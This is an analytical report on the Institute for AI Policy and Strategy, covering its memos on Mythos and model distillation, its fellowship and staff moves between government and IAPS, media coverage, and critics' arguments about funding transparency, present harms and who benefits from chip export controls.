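Rosen and Covino wrote their memo while the White House was still deciding how to respond to Mythos. Their ten proposals include having CAISI test the models that companies use internally, which can be more capable than the ones they sell, and having Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year. They also proposed that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence become a central hub for information about AI risks, that AI companies promise part of their computing power to automated safety and security research, and that a reserve corps of experts with security clearances be on call for emergencies.

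Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) write in *The Next Mythos Moments* that companies with early access to Mythos warned that it could undermine the security of critical infrastructure, and that officials then showed interest in clamping down. Figures aligned with Silicon Valley pushed back, and the White House released its policy in early June. This was apparently the executive order on AI innovation and security that IAPS's experts discussed in a published reaction, which identified both implementation problems and "opportunities to build on the administration's approach".

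The official text followed IAPS's proposals, but this account largely explains it without a think tank's influence. Companies raised the alarm and other industry figures resisted, and both had far more influence on the administration than IAPS did. IAPS may still have supplied details. A good test would be whether the order contains something as specific as IAPS's "REACT", a council of outside experts that could meet at short notice to assess a sudden AI threat. IAPS had proposed REACT under a slightly different name in March 2025, and the White House left it out of the Action Plan. Rosen and Covino proposed it again a year later.

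*When the world's at stake*, a War on the Rocks article about biological risks, cited the memo's proposal for an intelligence hub as one of several similar ideas. This is evidence that policy writers outside government noticed the proposal, but it doesn't show that officials used it.

IAPS has a slightly better case on distillation, in which a company sends a rival's leading model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The company gets some of the rival model's abilities for much less than they cost to develop. IAPS's first memo on distillation, which argued for "targeted government intervention", was online by 18 March 2026. A second memo then assessed a memorandum from the White House science office and a bill called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and recommended going further.

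The order of the two memos suggests that IAPS was making the case before the government acted, which it cannot show for Mythos. But the developers whose models were being copied had strong commercial reasons to ask for the same thing, and better evidence of the copying than IAPS had. IAPS's second memo also shows that the official measures fell short of what IAPS wanted.

### The fellowship

IAPS could also influence government through its people. Its AI Policy Fellowship pays participants to spend three months on a policy project with an experienced mentor. Fellows work with IAPS or a partner organisation, whereas the Horizon Institute, another group in the same funding network, places its fellows in federal offices.

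The program has grown quickly from 12 fellows in 2024. In 2025 IAPS chose 29 from over 5,600 applicants, or about one in 190. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists 28 people, ten of them senior fellows. The next cohort, in spring 2027, may have up to 45. The 2026 stipends were $15,000 for fellows and $22,000 for senior fellows, according to a job listing at Rutgers. If everyone worked full-time, the stipends totalled $490,000 (18 × $15,000 + 10 × $22,000), which is a lot for an organisation of IAPS's size.

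Many of the 2026 fellows already had government experience. Five of the ten senior fellows had served in the US military or a federal agency, including Yvette Bourcicot, a former senior Army official, and Fabio Garcia, a Marine Corps pilot. Others came from the British and Australian governments. One of the junior fellows, Ethan Chiu, had worked for the House Select Committee on China, which has championed the Chip Security Act. Chiu's fellowship began more than a year after the bill was introduced, so IAPS can't have influenced the bill through it.

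IAPS published what each of the twelve fellows in its 2024 cohort did next, and none took a new job in the US government. Seven went to think tanks or other research and policy groups, and one joined Microsoft. Bernardi hoped to work on AI policy in Britain. Christopher Covino, who had worked at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) before the fellowship, stayed on there as a contracted adviser.

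IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* mentions alumni in "industry, government, and at top think tanks", but the employers it names are all think tanks and other nonprofits. The claim about government may well be true, especially of the larger 2025 cohort. Without names, though, we can't tell which governments these alumni work for, or whether they worked there before the fellowship.

### Who has moved, and in which direction

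The table lists the moves for which IAPS or the person's biography gives both ends.

| Person | Before | After | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leigh Nolan | Defense Department, deputy assistant secretary | IAPS policy director | 2026 |
| Christopher Covino | CISA, contracted adviser | IAPS fellow, part-time adviser, then senior researcher | From 2024 |
| Nick Yap | Atlantic Council, co-director of a research lab | IAPS deputy director for frontier security | By April 2026 |
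| Christian Chung | IAPS fellow | RAND fellowship | After October 2024 |
| Romeo Dean | IAPS fellow | AI Futures Project | Planned for after graduation |
| Vinay Hiremath | IAPS fellow | Center for AI Governance (GovAI), London | After October 2024 |
| Tao Burga | IAPS fellow | Institute for Progress, non-resident fellow | After October 2024 |
| Amin Oueslati, Jonathan Schmidt, Tereza Zoumpalova | IAPS fellows | The Future Society, in Europe | After October 2024 |

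That makes two people who joined IAPS from federal work and no one named as leaving IAPS for it. Nolan is the more senior of the two. According to IAPS's *Leigh Nolan Appointed as Policy Director*, Nolan spent 14 years in national security posts and was most recently an acting principal deputy assistant secretary of defense. The IAPS job includes building relationships with government, and knowing how the Pentagon works and who works there is an obvious advantage in doing that.

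Covino is the closest IAPS has come to having someone in government and on its own staff at the same time. After the fellowship, Covino advised CISA and, part-time, IAPS. Covino had also drafted recommendations on AI 800-1, the NIST guidance on which IAPS commented. The IAPS biography *Christopher Covino* now describes the CISA role as a previous one. *After Mythos*, which Covino co-wrote, proposes that CISA help lead a trial of AI systems that test federal networks for weaknesses. Covino clearly knew what CISA does and could probably judge which proposals it would find practical. The biography doesn't mention whether CISA ever adopted any of them.

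Two other IAPS leaders have worked in the federal government, but neither joined directly from it. Jenny Marron held State Department jobs between 2010 and 2019, well before joining IAPS, according to IAPS's *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Welcomes Jennifer Marron as Director*. Just Security's *Jenny Marron* adds that Marron led policy and advocacy at InterAction, an alliance of aid organisations. Amanda El-Dakhakhni, who leads the chip work, worked in the Senate and the White House, then advised technology companies such as Uber before joining IAPS.

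Former officials can tell IAPS how decisions are made and whom to call, but they no longer make those decisions. A fellow who became a Senate aide or joined BIS would have more direct influence, but neither IAPS's fellowship pages nor its staff biographies document such a move.

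## How have the press and critics treated IAPS?

Reporters mostly treat IAPS as a source of technical knowledge about AI chips. Critics rarely name it, because they target the wider network of groups that Open Philanthropy funds. Their charge that the network neglects the present harms of AI applies fairly well to IAPS, but their complaint about hidden money applies poorly. Their suspicion that the rules the network proposes would favour leading AI companies is partly right, though for different reasons from the ones they gave in 2023.

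### What reporters use IAPS for

IAPS says it had more than 40 media features in 2025, in outlets including the Economist, the New York Times, TIME and RealClearPolitics. It lists the subjects as export controls, international governance and AI agents. The count is imprecise, since a "feature" could be a long interview, a single quoted sentence or an article by IAPS's own staff.

*Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, published by the AI policy newsletter Transformer in the second half of 2025, is a good example of how a reporter uses IAPS's work. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that smugglers operate through a shell company or distributor that legally imports the chips into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Most of the article's cost figures also came from IAPS. Its researchers thought that the firmware update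 for location checks might cost less than $1 million and that the rollout could take as little as six months. They also estimated that the system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

Those figures are the article's main answer to the industry's complaint that tracking would be burdensome. Transformer did check one of them, the cost of the landmarks. IAPS may have overestimated it, since the engineers who demonstrated location checks on H100 chips used ordinary Google cloud servers. Nvidia, which could have supplied its own figures, didn't respond.

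However, Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, takes money from the Future of Life Institute, which, like IAPS, worries about catastrophic AI risks. The article disclosed that donor but didn't mention who funds IAPS.

Broadcasters have mainly interviewed people associated with IAPS. Onni Aarne discussed the theft and misuse of AI chips on Federal News Network's "Federal Drive", according to IAPS, and Peter Wildeford appeared on The Daily Show at the end of 2025 to discuss artificial general intelligence. *Peter Wildeford*, a profile by the research training program MATS, lists further appearances on Good Morning America and in Politico and TechCrunch. It lists Wildeford as the current head of policy at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, and mentions IAPS as earlier work, so some of these appearances may not count as coverage of IAPS.

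IAPS staff also write for outside publications. Examples include the Lawfare article on whistleblowers and *AI Chip Smuggling is the Default, not the Exception*, in which Grunewald argued for stronger chip controls in the AI Policy Bulletin. Publication shows that an editor found the argument worth printing, which is weaker evidence of reputation than a reporter choosing to rely on IAPS's numbers.

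### The stories of 2023

Criticism began within weeks of IAPS's first publication. On 13 October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which was mainly about the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon pays the salaries of technology fellows who work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, as a 1970 law allows. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led the Senate majority leader's work on AI, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI companies, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

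Politico didn't name IAPS in that story or in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, its 30 December 2023 article about the clash between effective altruists and Washington's policy professionals. It probably left IAPS out because of its size. The RAND Corporation, which both stories discuss, received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, about four times the two known grants to IAPS combined. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had received $97 million by 2021.

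Other outlets repeated the October story, which made the criticism look better corroborated than it was. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, a Fortune newsletter (Lazzaro, 2023), described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence" and cited only Politico for the claim. Politico had found many of the fellows' placements on Horizon's public website.

IAPS appeared in Semafor on 20 October, in the article that reported its funding and its coordination with CNAS. At least part of that coordination was public, since the two organisations published joint papers. Matsakis also gave the personal view that IAPS and the separate polling group AIPI belonged to the same ideological tradition, and that lawmakers needed to hear from people outside "this bubble". In saying this, Matsakis was criticising the range of advice Congress gets, not accusing IAPS of anything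 improper.

The Politico stories suggest one possible link to the bills IAPS claims to have influenced. By December 2023, Rounds's office had two AI staffers whose salaries came from Open Philanthropy and leading AI companies. But Rounds introduced the whistleblower bill more than a year later, and there is no evidence that either staffer worked on it or dealt with IAPS.

### Criticism since 2025

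In autumn 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* extended the criticism of the network to IAPS's own subject by connecting Horizon to chip export controls. One fellow had supported such controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had studied them at BIS. Both received offers to continue working in government. Senator Jim Banks had also hosted a fellow, and in August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best chips. Banks's office didn't answer when asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that the host offices decide what fellows work on.

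The Examiner didn't mention IAPS, although IAPS works on the same subject with money from the same donor. Semafor's article appears to be the only critical news story that names IAPS, though there may well be others in smaller outlets. Industry groups have attacked the policies rather than the institute. Transformer reported that in July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee to oppose the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements and ask for a technical feasibility review first. The Trump administration has rejected some of IAPS's advice on chip sales but doesn't seem to have criticised the institute publicly.

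Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) raises a deeper objection to IAPS's chip work. The British think tank argues that chips won't remain a chokepoint, because better algorithms reduce the need for them and the grey market is growing faster than governments can police it. It would keep export controls but add other measures, such as thresholds on computing power and limits on access to finished models. IAPS would probably accept much of this, as it has been documenting the grey market since 2023 and has proposed additional measures of its own on cloud computing and distillation. The two disagree mostly about how much to expect from better enforcement.

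### Do future catastrophes crowd out present harms?

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that a fixation on existential dangers would distract lawmakers from the ways AI systems can already discriminate, spread misinformation, threaten copyright and weaken privacy. She said policies designed for the wrong problem would be "fundamentally inappropriate".

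Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued that the two sets of risks compete because Congress has little patience for technology and may make only one serious attempt at a law. If that attempt focuses on future catastrophes, people harmed by biased systems today could wait many years for protection. This argument would have force even if the catastrophic risks were real, which he doubted.

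Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher, told Politico that superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed staff to present issues as catastrophic to win more Open Philanthropy grants. The center replied that its work on large-scale biological threats began long before those grants.

Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, answered that being concerned about catastrophes doesn't mean dismissing other research. He said that pandemic preparedness had also looked speculative before COVID, and that data on disasters that haven't happened will always be scarce. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation and an ally of the movement, said that Washington could deal with both kinds of risk. But Hammond also showed the attitude the critics feared when he called questions about racial bias in face recognition a "major distraction" from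 regulating AI.

IAPS's publications support part of the criticism. Its publication list had more than 60 titles by April 2026, and none appears to be mainly about discrimination, copyright or personal privacy. About a quarter are about chips or export controls. Many of the rest cover cyberattacks, model testing or international institutions, and at least one is about deterrence and superintelligence.

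Much of this work, though, addresses problems that already exist, such as chip smuggling and attacks on public utilities and hospitals, so "speculative" describes it poorly. IAPS has proposed federal pilots of AI-enabled security testing for those utilities and hospitals. Its agenda does prioritize security over civil rights, but that is different from prioritizing the future over the present.

It is also hard to show that IAPS has crowded anything out. The chip bills went through the House Foreign Affairs Committee, while copyright law belongs to the judiciary committees, so a hearing on one takes little time from the other. The press still quotes critics who focus on present harms. The AI Now Institute, a research group sceptical of extinction claims, lists appearances by its experts in Axios, WIRED and the New York Times in November 2026. A month earlier, eight state attorneys general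 had sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Venkatasubramanian could fairly reply that newspaper quotations and state lawsuits are no substitute for a federal law.

### Is the money hidden?

Tim Stretton, who directs congressional oversight work at the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, argued that congressional fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest, or draft laws from which its backers could gain. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, suspected that paying fellows through Horizon masked the source of the money. Venkatasubramanian worried that lawmakers could adopt the network's policies without knowing about the conflicts of interest behind them.

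Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that the funder had played no active part in selecting, training or placing the fellows. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, denied screening applicants for their beliefs about AI risk. However, Politico had found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy welcomed ideological diversity but also said the program would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. The critics therefore had a reasonable case for fuller disclosure about Horizon.

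These critics would have a weaker case against IAPS. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy general support* publicly states the amount and purpose of its larger grant, and IAPS's home page links to its funding policy. IAPS doesn't place its fellows in congressional offices, so Stretton's objection doesn't apply.

A smaller remaining problem is that the disclosures are on websites few people visit, so someone who reads a quotation from an IAPS researcher in the news may never learn who pays for the research. IAPS could have helped with this in 2023 by answering Semafor's questions.

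### Who gains from the rules?

The critics' third charge concerned licensing. Raji argued that requiring a government licence to build advanced AI would entrench the few companies able to meet the requirements. Open Philanthropy also had close ties to two companies likely to benefit. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Dustin Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president.

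Levine replied that such rules would burden the richest companies and spare start-ups, whose models are less dangerous. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy.

Who is right depends on which developers need a licence. Suppose a licence costs $20 million a year. If every developer needs one, a start-up with $10 million in revenue has to close, while OpenAI can easily afford it. If only developers of very large models need one, the start-up pays nothing at first, but has to start paying just as it grows big enough to challenge the leaders. Levine's argument is therefore sound for companies that stay small, but much weaker for those that try to grow.

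No title on IAPS's publication list is about licensing AI developers. The table shows who would probably pay for IAPS's proposals and who would probably gain from them.

| Proposal | Who bears the cost | Who probably gains commercially |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter limits on chip sales to China | Nvidia and other chip makers | US AI developers with Chinese rivals |
| Location checks on exported chips | Chip makers and their foreign customers | Companies that sell verification technology |
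| Limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies | Cloud providers | US AI developers with Chinese rivals |
| Action against distillation | Companies that copy leading models | OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading developers |
| Government tests of models used inside AI companies | Leading developers | Nobody obvious |
| Security testing for hospitals and utilities | Taxpayers | Companies that sell the testing tools |

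The technology industry as a whole doesn't benefit from this agenda. Nvidia has fought chip controls hard, and Jensen Huang had to lobby President Trump personally to get him to drop the ban on H20 sales, according to Phenomenal World (2025). Cloud providers would also lose customers, since IAPS wants BIS to regulate how Chinese developers rent advanced American chips through data centers outside China.

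Leading AI developers, however, could gain a good deal. Chinese companies would find it harder to compete with fewer chips, and measures against distillation would directly protect the most expensive American models. IAPS wrote in its letter for 2025 that Chinese models dominate open source. Those models give American start-ups a cheap alternative to OpenAI and Anthropic, so slowing Chinese development would also strengthen the leading developers at home. Raji's concern about concentration therefore applies to IAPS's agenda, but through reduced foreign competition rather than licensing.

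That doesn't mean the companies are behind the agenda, since IAPS also wants the government to test the models that developers use internally, which they would be unlikely to choose for themselves. The companies don't have a common position either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that American firms aren't currently short of high-end chips, the Washington Examiner noted. Greg Brockman, also of OpenAI, helped fund Leading the Future, a political action committee that started with more than $100 million and aimed to discourage AI regulation, according to Hashim and Irwin.

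### Shared funding and shared direction

Open Philanthropy has clearly chosen to support work on chip controls, and IAPS is only one of the recipients. In May 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology announced a project, supported by Open Philanthropy, to study failures of chip export enforcement and develop a framework for stronger policy (IST, 2025). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the campaign arm of another grantee, promotes the Chip Security Act. A congressional aide who hears similar advice from these two groups, IAPS and CNAS might count four independent opinions, even though one donor has supported all four organisations. This problem applies to IAPS even if every researcher is sincere.

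A donor can produce such agreement without giving orders, by funding people who already hold the view. Open Philanthropy gave IAPS general support, which leaves IAPS free to choose its topics, whereas the Institute for Security and Technology received support for a specific chip project. IAPS still has an obvious reason to stay close to the interests of its dominant donor, but there is no public evidence that Open Philanthropy dictated any of IAPS's recommendations.

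Groups with the same donor can also reach different conclusions. CSET, which has depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, published a report in 2026 on what location verification can and cannot do for export enforcement. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with one of the report's authors for CSET's newsletter, treats the method's feasibility, cost and value to national security as open questions, while advocates of the Chip Security Act tend to present them as settled.

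Support for chip controls also extends well beyond effective altruism. The Washington Examiner counted national security hawks among the supporters. Hammond later wrote a post with Grunewald calling for a bigger BIS budget, and IAPS lists it among its publications. Hammond works at the Foundation for American Innovation, as does Zach Graves, who was among the critics of effective altruism in Politico's December story. Some conservative supporters do have ties to the network, however. The Heritage Foundation, which published a commentary in favour of chip tracking, has taken Horizon fellows.
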